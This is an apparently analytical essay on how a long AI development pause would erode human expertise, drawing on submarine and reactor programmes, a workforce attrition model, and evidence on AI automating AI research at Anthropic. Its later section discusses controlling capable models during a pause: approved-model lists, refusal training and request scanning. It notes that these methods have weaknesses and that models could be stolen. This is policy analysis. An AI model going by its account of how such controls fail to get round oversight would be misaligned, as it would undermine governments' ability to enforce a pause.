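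A second RAND study, published in 2011, describes how the workforce at the Barrow shipyard, in north-west England, fell from more than 13,000 people to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The navy commissioned the last Vanguard boat in November 1999 and Astute in August 2010, so the production gap was almost 11 years.

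Barrow built an oil tanker and amphibious ships for the navy in the meantime. This work kept some people employed, but simple surface ships are very different from nuclear submarines, and the projects also took designers away from Astute. The ministry lost expertise too. It had about 50 people at the yard overseeing the Vanguard boats, and it later cut that number to four.

Some of the trouble that followed seems to have come from lost know-how. Suppliers had left the industry, so much of the equipment the designers had planned to reuse was no longer available. Knowledge of how to manage a complex build had "evaporated", and the yard's methods had fallen behind those of American yards. At Barrow, no pipe was longer than two metres, the length a worker could carry down into the boat, so the pipework needed many welds.

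The craftsmen were used to drawings with little detail and relied on years of experience to decide how to build from them. New design software replaced this tacit knowledge with explicit steps in the drawings. At first this made things worse, because the yard lost more time while its workers learned to follow the new drawings and designers adapted the drawings to the workers.

The yard had also not tested the first boat of a class for almost 17 years. Three months after Astute's launch in June 2007, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal. Engineers first thought they would have to cut a hole in the hull to replace the equipment, but found a way to repair it in place.

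By August 2002 the project was more than three years late. The ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, which assigned about 100 experienced designers and managers to it. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the rest sent drawings from the United States over a secure link. They set up the design software, helped write a master schedule and taught the yard's workers to fit out sections of the hull before joining them. One Electric Boat employee eventually became Astute's project director. Britain could recover faster because an ally had never stopped building submarines. After a worldwide AI pause, no laboratory could get help from another that had kept working.

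The final cost of the gap is hard to determine from the accounts. RAND cites a 2009 audit that put the first boat 57 months late and the contract £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price.

### How much of Astute's overrun came from the gap?

RAND's 2011 study calls the gap a "big contributor" to Astute's problems but gives no percentage. The 2005 study warned that it would be difficult to separate the gap from the other causes, and there were plenty of those:

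- **An inexperienced contractor.** The ministry gave the contract to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. Its design team worked near London, far from Barrow, and the yard changed owners repeatedly.
- **A design that was newer than planned.** The ministry expected that only four of the 13 major systems would be new. In the end ten were new or heavily modified.
- **Bad incentives.** The contractor earned payments for installing pipe and cable, so the yard installed them before the design was ready and later had to rip some of them out.
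- **A price that was too low.** The ministry bargained GEC Marconi down to £2.4 billion, and the allowance for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million.

Some of the later delay was deliberate. *The Major Projects Report 2011*, by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that Astute's costs had risen by £1 billion in three years and that the seven planned boats had slipped by an average of 28 months. In its summary, the office attributed the largest part of that year's cost growth across major defence projects to central planning decisions, including one to delay Astute to help balance the ministry's budget.

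The low price shows why overruns are an imperfect measure of lost skill. They depend on the predicted cost as well as the actual one. RAND's main criticism is that the ministry didn't allow for the cost of rebuilding the industry. If it had, the same loss of skill would have produced a higher price and a smaller overrun. The losing bidder, which then owned the Barrow yard, had allowed for higher costs from suppliers that hadn't made submarine equipment for years, but the ministry thought its bid expensive.

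### Keeping a design team between classes

RAND estimated that Britain would need to keep about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen, including some at the main suppliers, to be able to design another submarine later. Some specialities would need only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering would need about two dozen each. The team would cost perhaps £15 million a year.

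The core team of 200 could not have designed a submarine alone. RAND expected the next design to need about 750 people at its peak, six years after the project's formal approval. The core team would start recruiting a year or two before approval, first from people who had designed other kinds of ship and then from outside the industry. The few people who could lead a whole design were the hardest to replace, because they took 10 to 15 years to develop.

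At £15 million a year, a core team would have cost about £255 million over the 17 years between Vanguard and Astute, less than a fifth of the overrun. The team could have prevented only some of that overrun, because it would not have fixed the contract or included the welders and fitters.

Finding useful work for such a team is also hard. RAND suggested improving the current class step by step, designing boats that the navy might never build, and designing unmanned underwater vehicles. Even all three together might not provide enough work, or the right kind of work. An AI laboratory that spent a pause designing models it wasn't allowed to train would have a similar problem.

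The United States faced its own gap a few years later. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, found that keeping surplus designers was cheaper than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. In the main scenario, where the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years, costs were lowest if Electric Boat kept at least about 800 designers and engineers and the other submarine yard, Newport News, kept about 1,050.

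These numbers are much higher than Britain's 200, partly because the British estimate is for the smallest team that could preserve the skill. The American numbers are the staffing levels that would make the next design cheapest, and they include people still needed for existing work. American submarine designs had also typically taken two to three times as much effort as British ones.

Schank and colleagues preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design in 2009 and spreading the work over 20 years, although parts of the design might be obsolete by the time the first boat was launched. The US Navy began work on its next class, the Columbia, around that time. The Columbia class shares its missile compartment design with Britain's next class.

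Britain kept the Barrow shipyard working on the remaining Astute boats, and the ministry raised its staff there to more than 30. The ministry also took back responsibility for design decisions on later boats and planned to work more closely with its main suppliers.

Writing down lessons is much cheaper than paying a team. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends that organisations document both good and bad lessons and use them to get through periods without design work. It adds that later managers need to know the circumstances of each programme, because not every lesson will apply to the next one.

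### Three reactor projects

Nuclear power stations had longer gaps and larger overruns. In the table, each gap starts from the previous time anyone in the country began building a reactor.

| Project | Gap | Planned opening | Actual opening | Planned cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | about 30 years | 2009 | 2023 | €3 billion | about €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 16 years | 2012 | 2024 | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion |
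| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | about 35 years | 2016 and 2017 | 2023 and 2024 | about $14 billion | over $30 billion |

The costs come from different years and cover different things, so they allow only a rough comparison. The opening dates mark the start of regular production, except for Flamanville's, which marks its first supply of power to the grid. Vogtle, the American project, had the longest gap but the shortest delay, about seven years compared with 12 or more for the other two. It should have done worst if lost skill were the main cause and grew steadily with time. Three projects are too few to settle whether that was so, particularly as Vogtle used a different reactor design.

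The other two are EPRs, large reactors that French and German companies designed together. EDF, the electricity company that was building the French one, asked Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to investigate the project. For his report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), Folz read EDF's internal documents and conducted about 70 interviews.

When EDF considered building an EPR in the early 2000s, it had no immediate need for the electricity. One reason to build it was to preserve the industry's skills until France had to replace its older reactors. But the industry had already lost many of those skills. Experienced specialists had retired, and those who remained had lost skills they no longer used, even though they still had plenty of maintenance work on existing reactors.

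Folz singles out welding. In 2010 the reactor's supplier, Areva NP, found defects in 80% of the welds that held fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and the repairs took until 2015. Inspectors passed the welds on the brackets for a crane inside the reactor building, but many turned out to be faulty, which delayed the project by more than a year. Welds on the main steam pipes, made between 2013 and 2016, did not meet the required quality, and the safety regulator insisted that EDF fix eight that were very hard to reach before starting the reactor.

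Some of these mistakes came from a shortage of qualified welders, and others from companies that didn't know the work well enough. Folz thinks inspectors had also lost skill and that paperwork distracted them from watching the manual work closely. The loss of skill affected office work too. EDF's engineers demanded that the reactor's base be flatter than was technically possible, and the company had to hire specialists in managing complex projects because it had too few.

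Others in France also saw a skills problem. The French parliament's report on the Flamanville reactor's welds, *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Assemblée nationale), attributes the defects "in part" to a certain loss of industrial skills. The finance minister gave EDF a month to produce a plan for dealing with problems such as skills shortages, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*.

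### What share did lost skill have?

EDF sorted Flamanville's extra costs, as estimated in 2015, into four categories. Folz considers the result imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, but still useful.

| Reason for the extra cost | Contracts with suppliers | Studies and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| More material or work than planned | 35% | 27% |
| New regulation | 12% | 20% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% |
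| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind difficulties | 38% | 9% |
| **Total increase** | **about €5.6 billion** | **about €1.7 billion** |

The breakdown has no category for lost skill. Bad welds would mostly show up as mishaps or delay, which together account for 53% of the increase in both columns. Those two categories also include accidents and the ordinary trouble of building something for the first time, so if lost skill affected only those two, its share could be anything up to about half. Lost skill may also have raised the first category, since a more experienced EDF might have better estimated how much concrete and pipe it needed.

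The original schedule was unrealistic even for an experienced builder. EDF promised to finish Flamanville in 54 months. Civaux 2, the last reactor it had built, had taken 98 months just to reach fuel loading, and Chooz B1, the first of that series, had taken 142. In 2019 EDF expected to load Flamanville's fuel after about 180 months, an estimate that proved more than a year too short. Even that estimate was about three years longer than Chooz B1 had taken, the nearest precedent because it was also a first of its kind, and over ten years longer than EDF had promised.

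Folz also describes management failures that are hard to separate from lost skill. EDF began building with the detailed design barely started, and later made about 4,500 changes to it. The engineering took over 20 million hours instead of the planned five million. Nobody ran the project full-time until 2015. EDF signed fixed-price contracts based on its low estimates, then argued with suppliers over the extra work. Meanwhile, France changed its rules for nuclear pressure equipment, and manufacturers spent years working out what the new rules meant.

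A company that had built a reactor five years earlier would probably have known not to start building before the design was finished. If so, some of the bad management was due to lost skill. But GEC Marconi and the British ministry made the same mistake on Astute while under pressure to keep to an unrealistic schedule, and experienced companies sometimes give in to that pressure too.

### Countries that kept building

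China is the best comparison, because it built two EPRs at Taishan after about 20 years of steady reactor construction. It was also building at several other sites at the time, so the project could draw on a large and growing supply of trained people, including welders.

The Taishan reactors took 110 and 113 months to build instead of the planned 52, and cost about 60% more than budgeted. So even with plenty of skilled workers, an EPR took more than twice as long as planned. Flamanville overran by at least twelve and a half years. If an EPR would have run nearly five years late anywhere, as it did at Taishan, then lost skill and all the other problems specific to the French project together account for the remaining seven or eight.

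Lost skill probably accounts for much less than all of that remainder. Folz points out that the Chinese builders started later and could learn from mistakes in Finland and France. They had a roomier site, and when a part for the first reactor was missing or faulty, they could take one from the second. The project's leaders also worked at the site from beginning to end, which Folz considers more important than the other advantages.

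South Korea has also built reactors almost continuously since the 1970s, and that regular practice has kept its builders skilled. Shin Kori 3, the first of a larger Korean design, took about eight years to build, from 2008 to 2016, less than half as long as Flamanville. It still opened about three years late, partly because suppliers had forged safety certificates for its control cables and the builders had to replace the cables.

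### Finished, late and expensive

Britain got its submarine, and all three power stations now produce electricity. In these cases, a gap of one to three decades made a restart slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The countries still had related industries and could hire foreign companies or ask an ally for help.

However, these are the projects that survived. At almost the same time as work began at Vogtle, two companies in South Carolina started building two reactors of the same design. They abandoned both reactors in 2017, after spending about $9 billion, when the company supplying both their project and Vogtle went bankrupt. Vogtle's owners faced the same bankruptcy and shortage of experience, but decided to keep paying for construction.

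## What ten to fifty years of pause would do to the people

The Barrow yard built other ships while Britain was not building nuclear submarines, and French engineers maintained old reactors before they started on Flamanville. AI engineers would also keep some of their skills through a pause if they had related work. How much related work they had would depend on the rules of the pause.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, people could still train models of modest size and run existing ones, so they could stay fairly good at both. They would get out of practice at keeping the largest training runs going and at judging new methods.

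| Work | Rule in the draft treaty | Practice it would give |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Small experiments, writing and debugging training code |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and may use only listed methods | Complete runs, though none both large and long |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Very little |
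| Further training of models older than the treaty | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP | Post-training on a modest scale |
| Running existing models | Allowed on monitored chips | Keeping large clusters working, but not training on them |
| Research into better general-purpose methods | Prohibited or monitored | Little that is legal |

### What people could still practise

Even the smallest category would allow a lot of practice. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, if the chips worked at full speed. At a more realistic half speed, it would take two weeks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and could stay outside the monitored facilities, so a university department could own a set.

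For larger runs, a laboratory would have to give inspectors access to its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. A run at the 10²⁴ limit would occupy 1,000 H100s for a little over three weeks at half their peak speed. That is long enough for many things to go wrong, as they did for the OPT team, which used about as many older chips.

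With 10,000 H100s, the same run would finish in under two and a half days. Engineers could practise starting a very large job, but they could not learn to keep one going for months. The largest run known as of early 2025 used about 460 times as much computing as the limit allows.

The list of approved methods could damage people's skills as much as the cap would. Engineers would repeat known methods, so they would get little practice at judging whether a new one was worth trying. The authority would also pre-approve some small changes for engineers to make during a run. Marin's team rescued its 32-billion-parameter model by altering the attention mechanism partway through training, but an inspector might well refuse to call that a small change. Engineers could then lose practice at this kind of improvising, which is one of the hardest skills to learn from documents.

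Companies that served existing models would still need people to replace failed chips and keep the software working. But the authority could also limit how fast the chips in a cluster exchange data, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. An engineer could then spend twenty years maintaining a huge cluster whose connections were too slow to train a large model.

Expertise in post-training would suffer less. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter distilled model on about four billion tokens of R1's answers. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through that text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount that would need approval. A team could repeat work of this kind many times a year, but it could not learn to do the largest training runs by trial and error.

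### How much research would go on anyway

Some people would probably continue the prohibited research in secret, and they would not need many chips. Scher cites a 2025 analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them properly would take more chips, which are easier to detect.

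He guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The draft treaty does not set penalties, but he thinks they could include prison. He also expects stigma to deter people and investors to withdraw. If effort were proportional to the number of people, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 technical staff at top companies would carry on. His guess could also mean that a larger number would do the research occasionally.

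Scher says the estimate depends on how credible the enforcement is. If he is roughly right, at least nine-tenths of the practice that keeps research skills fresh would stop soon after the ban, years before most researchers forgot how to do the work. Those who carried on could not publish, hire openly or use a monitored cluster, so they would find it hard to teach others.

### Former Soviet weapons scientists

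Inspectors would want to know where the former frontier researchers were. The draft treaty suggests interviewing them, keeping track of their jobs, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. People are easiest to track when they have steady jobs with known employers. The employers most likely to want these researchers do work close to what they did before, so those jobs would also preserve their skills.

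In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call human expertise a "critical node" for controlling AI. They suggest steering key researchers towards safer work, and name former Soviet scientists as a case to study. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their work or much of their pay, and Western governments worried that they would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The International Science and Technology Center opened in 1994 to keep nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for monitoring AI researchers' employment and for paying people as well as threatening them.

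In the same year, the US Department of Energy set up a sister programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, for which there is detailed evidence. It supplemented scientists' existing salaries in return for nonmilitary work, paid some participants through the Center, and aimed to create lasting private-sector jobs for them. The department said the programme had supported more than 16,770 people by 2007.

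GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) looked at payments to 6,453 scientists on 97 projects. More than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 15% were born in 1970 or later, which made them too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole programme.

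Congressman John Dingell asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists (Bellona, 2008). Some of the institutes also provided expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. This led some lawmakers to question whether the programme was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme (Arnaudo, *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*).

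Senior staff at the Livermore laboratory told GAO that projects should take scientists of any age, because weapons expertise can pass from one generation to the next. That is a reasonable argument for watching the students as well as the veterans, but it also means the programme helped pay for the places where the two groups worked together.

GAO did not test whether anyone had kept the ability to design a weapon. Many of the projects, such as one in Ukraine to develop straw-burning boilers, would have given little practice at it. The case is therefore better evidence that such payments keep institutes open and attract recruits than that they preserve a particular skill. It also suggests that a government could reduce the conflict by paying for jobs that are easy to observe but far removed from the old work, if the researchers would take them.

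That would be harder with AI. Many of the obvious jobs for a former frontier engineer, in medical AI or self-driving cars, involve training models, and the draft treaty explicitly encourages such work.

Keeping track of people was difficult too. The Russian government refused to provide scientists' résumés, and one project that proposed 27 participants ended up paying 152. Thirteen years after the programme began, the Department of Energy still had no plan for ending it, although a senior Russian official said his country's scientists no longer posed a risk. A thirty-year pause would need payments for more than twice those thirteen years.

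### How fast people leave a field

The pool would shrink more slowly if most people stayed in related work. The best evidence on how long they might stay is about academic scientists. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) found that careers in three disciplines had become much shorter over half a century.

Half of the scientists who entered a field together in the 1960s were still there 35 years later, according to *New Study*, AdjunctNation's news report on research covering more than 100,000 careers. Later entrants left much sooner. The number of new PhDs had risen faster than the number of academic posts, which probably explains part of the change.

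Milojević and colleagues also found that nothing about scientists' early work, including how much they published and how often they were cited, reliably predicted who would stay. If AI is similar, the people still in related work after twenty years would not necessarily be the best of the original group.

These findings are an imperfect guide to AI engineers. The study relied on publication records, and someone who stops publishing may still be doing the work. In one field of biology, *TeamTree analysis* found that most authors had published in only one year. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* found that the length of publishing careers varies by field, so the study's three disciplines may not represent AI.

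Two assumed rates of departure cover a plausible range for a pause. In the slow case, half of the people still in related work leave every 20 years, or about 3.4% a year. In the fast case, half leave every five years, or about 13% a year. The fast rate is close to the 11% or 12% of recent hires who were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind each year, though some of them will have stayed in the field. The number of American scientists who had tested nuclear weapons fell by 5% to 9% a year after testing ended. That decline lies between the two cases, though it includes retirements.

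### A model of the pool

The number of people still able to build a frontier model after *t* years is roughly

able(*t*) = *N* × *S*(*t*) × [*F*(*t*) + (1 − *F*(*t*)) × *R*(*t*)].

*N* is the starting number of people, here the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies. *S* is the share who are alive and of working age, and *F* is the share of those who are still in related work. *R* is the share of the rest who could still do the job, perhaps after some retraining. The formula assumes that everyone still in related work could do the job, and it leaves out anyone who learned the work after the pause began.

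To estimate *S*, we need to know how old the researchers are, and reliable figures are hard to find. Engineers with doctorates in the United States had an average age of 49 in both 2003 and 2013, according to *Recent trends in the U.S. Behavioral and Social Sciences Research (BSSR) workforce*. The staff of frontier laboratories are probably much younger, since many of them are recent graduates. The engineers' average age stayed the same because new people kept joining. In a group that nobody joins, the average age would rise by almost a year every year.

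Suppose the 5,000 people are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 45, and everyone stops working at 70. With death rates like those in rich countries today, *S* would be about 0.98 after ten years, 0.95 after twenty and 0.70 after thirty. After fifty years it would be zero, because the youngest would be 75. These values are rough assumptions and do not come from a survey.

The table sets *R* to 0.2, which is a guess, and to zero, which is the worst case. After 20 years in the slow case, *F* is 0.5 and the formula gives 5,000 × 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2,850 people.

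| Years of pause | Still in related work, slow / fast | Able, slow, *R* = 0.2 | Able, slow, *R* = 0 | Able, fast, *R* = 0.2 | Able, fast, *R* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% / 25% | 3,750 | 3,460 | 1,960 | 1,230 |
| 20 | 50% / 6% | 2,850 | 2,380 | 1,190 | 300 |
| 30 | 35% / 1.6% | 1,690 | 1,240 | 740 | 55 |
| 50 | 18% / 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the first twenty years, the pool shrinks almost entirely because people change careers. Death and retirement remove only 250 of the 5,000 people. With *R* at 0.2, career change removes another 1,900 in the slow case and about 3,560 in the fast case.

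In the third decade, death and retirement overtake career change as the main cause of loss. Between years 20 and 30, they cut the pool by 26%, while career change cuts it by 20% in the slow case and 15% in the fast one. The whole group then reaches retirement within about 20 years. The simple formula, with a constant loss of 5% a year, would still leave about 385 of the 5,000 after fifty years because it doesn't account for the whole group aging at once.

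How well people remember the work matters much more if they leave quickly. In the slow case, most of the people counted as able after 20 years never left related work, so setting *R* to zero lowers the result by only a sixth. In the fast case, three-quarters of them would be in other fields, and a laboratory would have to find them, persuade them to come back, and give them time to relearn. Keeping *R* at 0.2 for thirty years is probably too optimistic, since people would have had longer to forget.

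A programme that kept former researchers in related jobs would move the pool from the fast case towards the slow one. After 20 years, that could mean 2,850 able people instead of 1,190. If leavers forgot everything, the pool would be eight times as large with the programme as without it. Paying for these jobs would therefore undermine a government's aim if it wanted the pause to be hard to reverse, but would bring two benefits for the same money if it expected to restart.

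Several of the assumptions could easily be wrong:

- **Related work may not be close enough.** If it kept only half of those who stayed able to build a frontier model, the slow result after 20 years would drop from 2,850 to about 1,660.
- **The researchers may be older.** If their average age at the start were 49, nearly half would be past 70 after 20 years, and all the results for that year would fall by about half.
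- **The starting number may be too high.** Perhaps 1,000 of the 5,000 have had charge of part of a large training run. For that group, every number of people in the table should be divided by five.

### After fifty years

By year 50, perhaps 40% of the original staff would still be alive, aged between 75 and 95. Some could answer questions, but people who had learned the work during the pause would have to do it.

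A small number of newcomers each year could keep a group going. If the same number of people join every year, the group's size eventually settles at that number multiplied by the average number of years they stay. Twenty newcomers a year who stayed for an average of 25 years would sustain a group of 500. If half of those remaining left every five years, the average stay would be about seven years and the group would settle at about 140 people.

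Whether anyone could legally teach them would depend on how the authority interpreted the treaty. The draft forbids countries to assist prohibited research, and its examples of assistance include teaching and supervising. For software, the prohibition mainly covers methods that would improve the training of general-purpose models or help people avoid monitoring.

A university could presumably still teach students to train a small model with approved methods and let them practise on 16 chips of its own, but a professor probably could not supervise a thesis on a much more efficient way to train large models. The authority could widen the definition later, and a cautious university might drop the subject before it had to. Students would also have less reason to choose it if there were few jobs.

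If teaching continued from the start of the pause, some researchers in year 50 could still have been taught by people who had trained frontier models. A researcher who was 30 when the pause began could teach until about year 35, and a student who was 25 that year would be 40 in year 50. The student would have learned from someone with first-hand experience, as the younger nuclear weapons designers did after 1992, but would never have trained a frontier model.

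If nobody taught for the first forty years, that link would be gone. Newcomers would have to start from documents, old code and whatever the last retired researchers could remember. MacKenzie and Spinardi had a similar case in mind when they suggested that people might have to reinvent nuclear weapons after two generations.

Barnett and Scher say a halt should last as long as it is needed, "be that years, decades, or centuries". They also ask whether a secure, closely monitored project could keep developing advanced AI during the halt, and compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Such a project would give regular practice in the work everyone else had to stop to a small group of people, who could train their successors. The draft treaty lists creating a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so its supporters might need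 experienced people before the pause ended.

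## AI systems that hold the expertise themselves

After a long pause, newcomers might be able to learn from AI models as well as from old documents and retired researchers. AI models already do much of the work of building new ones, and a stored copy of a model doesn't lose its abilities over time. The number of people who remembered the work would matter less if such models stayed in use. But if governments withdrew them, the remaining people might be less practised than their years of experience suggest, because AI had done so much of their work.

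### How much of the work AI does

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes figures on how its staff use its model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The company's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who has the expertise, since an engineer who knows exactly what to build can have a model write the code.

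In September Anthropic published an index that comes closer to the question. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated each one was. The ratings follow a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes:

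| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without a person | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | Does large parts of a task under close direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than that, or nothing | Under 10% |

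The share of the work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26%. Such a steep rise deserves some suspicion because the same family of models did the work and graded it. Even if the grades are right, a person who understood the task supervised all of the work Claude led.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

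The only detailed outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes entirely on its own.

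Anthropic's employees believe the effect on their own work is much larger. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, let them produce about four times as much. By October, users of the company's best unreleased model put the gain at about twelve times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal answers very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that Mythos sped up their labour by only about 1.55 times.

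It is hard for outsiders to tell how far AI research has been automated. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that what is known about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

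All the figures above measure what experts achieve with AI, so they can't show how much it would help people who lacked the expertise. A more useful test for a restart would be to give chips and a capable model to people who had never worked on a large training run, and see whether they could complete one.

### Where the work still needs people

Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude is best at well-defined technical work. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training.

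Claude has also done the kind of diagnosis that SmolLM3's engineers did when their model fell behind. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. Anthropic chose this example itself, so it shows that Claude can do this work but not how often it succeeds.

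Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic reviewed sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

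These cases alone don't show that the models have research judgement, because the researcher had chosen poorly in every one. Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that always followed the model would therefore avoid some mistakes but overturn many good decisions, so it would still need someone who could tell when to follow it.

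Results on longer projects are also mixed. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Judging which small-scale results will hold up at full size is a large part of a frontier researcher's job.

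In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, with no fixed score to improve. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the outcome fits McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

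### If the models stay available

Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and chips until AI passes a certain level of ability, after which research needs only chips. Past that level, the minimum number of people for a restart in the simple formula for how long the pool would last would fall to almost nothing, so it would hardly matter how many veterans had retired.

AI has apparently not reached that level, since Claude did none of the work in Anthropic's index without a person. But in the past year it has taken over more of the work than a newcomer could learn from most careers' worth of training. A pause might not begin for several years, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

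Even a model that couldn't run a laboratory might be able to teach, as working instructors taught the recalled army reservists. A stored model could answer a graduate's questions about a loss curve at any hour and check the graduate's code. It could also read the whole archive, which would make the archive easier to use.

A stored model may be less useful than Claude is at Anthropic today, because Claude works there with the company's code, its internal messages and colleagues who notice when it goes wrong. A copy running elsewhere thirty years later would have only its training and whatever records people had saved. If nobody had written down why a certain setting worked, the model probably couldn't explain it. Its training also wouldn't cover chips designed later, though it could read their manuals.

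The results above come from closed models, and the ones behind METR's latest figures have not been released. Their owners could delete them or block access to them during a pause. Open-weight models would be much harder to withdraw, and running one takes far fewer chips than training one. If open models reach the level that Scher describes before a pause begins, private parties around the world would have the know-how for a restart.

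### Withdrawing the models

For that reason, Scher considers ways to keep capable models from doing prohibited research, beyond the draft treaty's monitoring of the chips that run them. Governments could let chips run only approved models. They could have developers remove a model's knowledge of AI research or train it to refuse such work, or they could scan every request for signs of prohibited research. Scher thinks all the methods for making a model safe to approve currently have serious weaknesses. He also doubts that companies' security could stop a well-funded state from stealing a model.

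Another option is to stop such models from being built. For example, Scher suggests that code could be capped at 5% of a model's training data. The SmolLM3 team settled on 10%, so even that small model would break the rule. The cap would also limit engineers' practice, because they would be learning on models with an unusual mixture of data.

Withdrawal would probably work best against companies that obey the law. They would lose their most capable assistants, while a secret project with a stolen or downloaded copy of a model would keep using it.

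METR's estimates give a rough idea of the immediate loss. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, losing AI would slow the company to about 1.2 times its old pace. But that assumes its staff could still work as well unaided as they did before, which may not be true.

### What people stop practising

One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". The company chose to publish these remarks, and they may not be typical. They are consistent with an earlier survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), in which some feared losing the technical skills they needed to check Claude's work.

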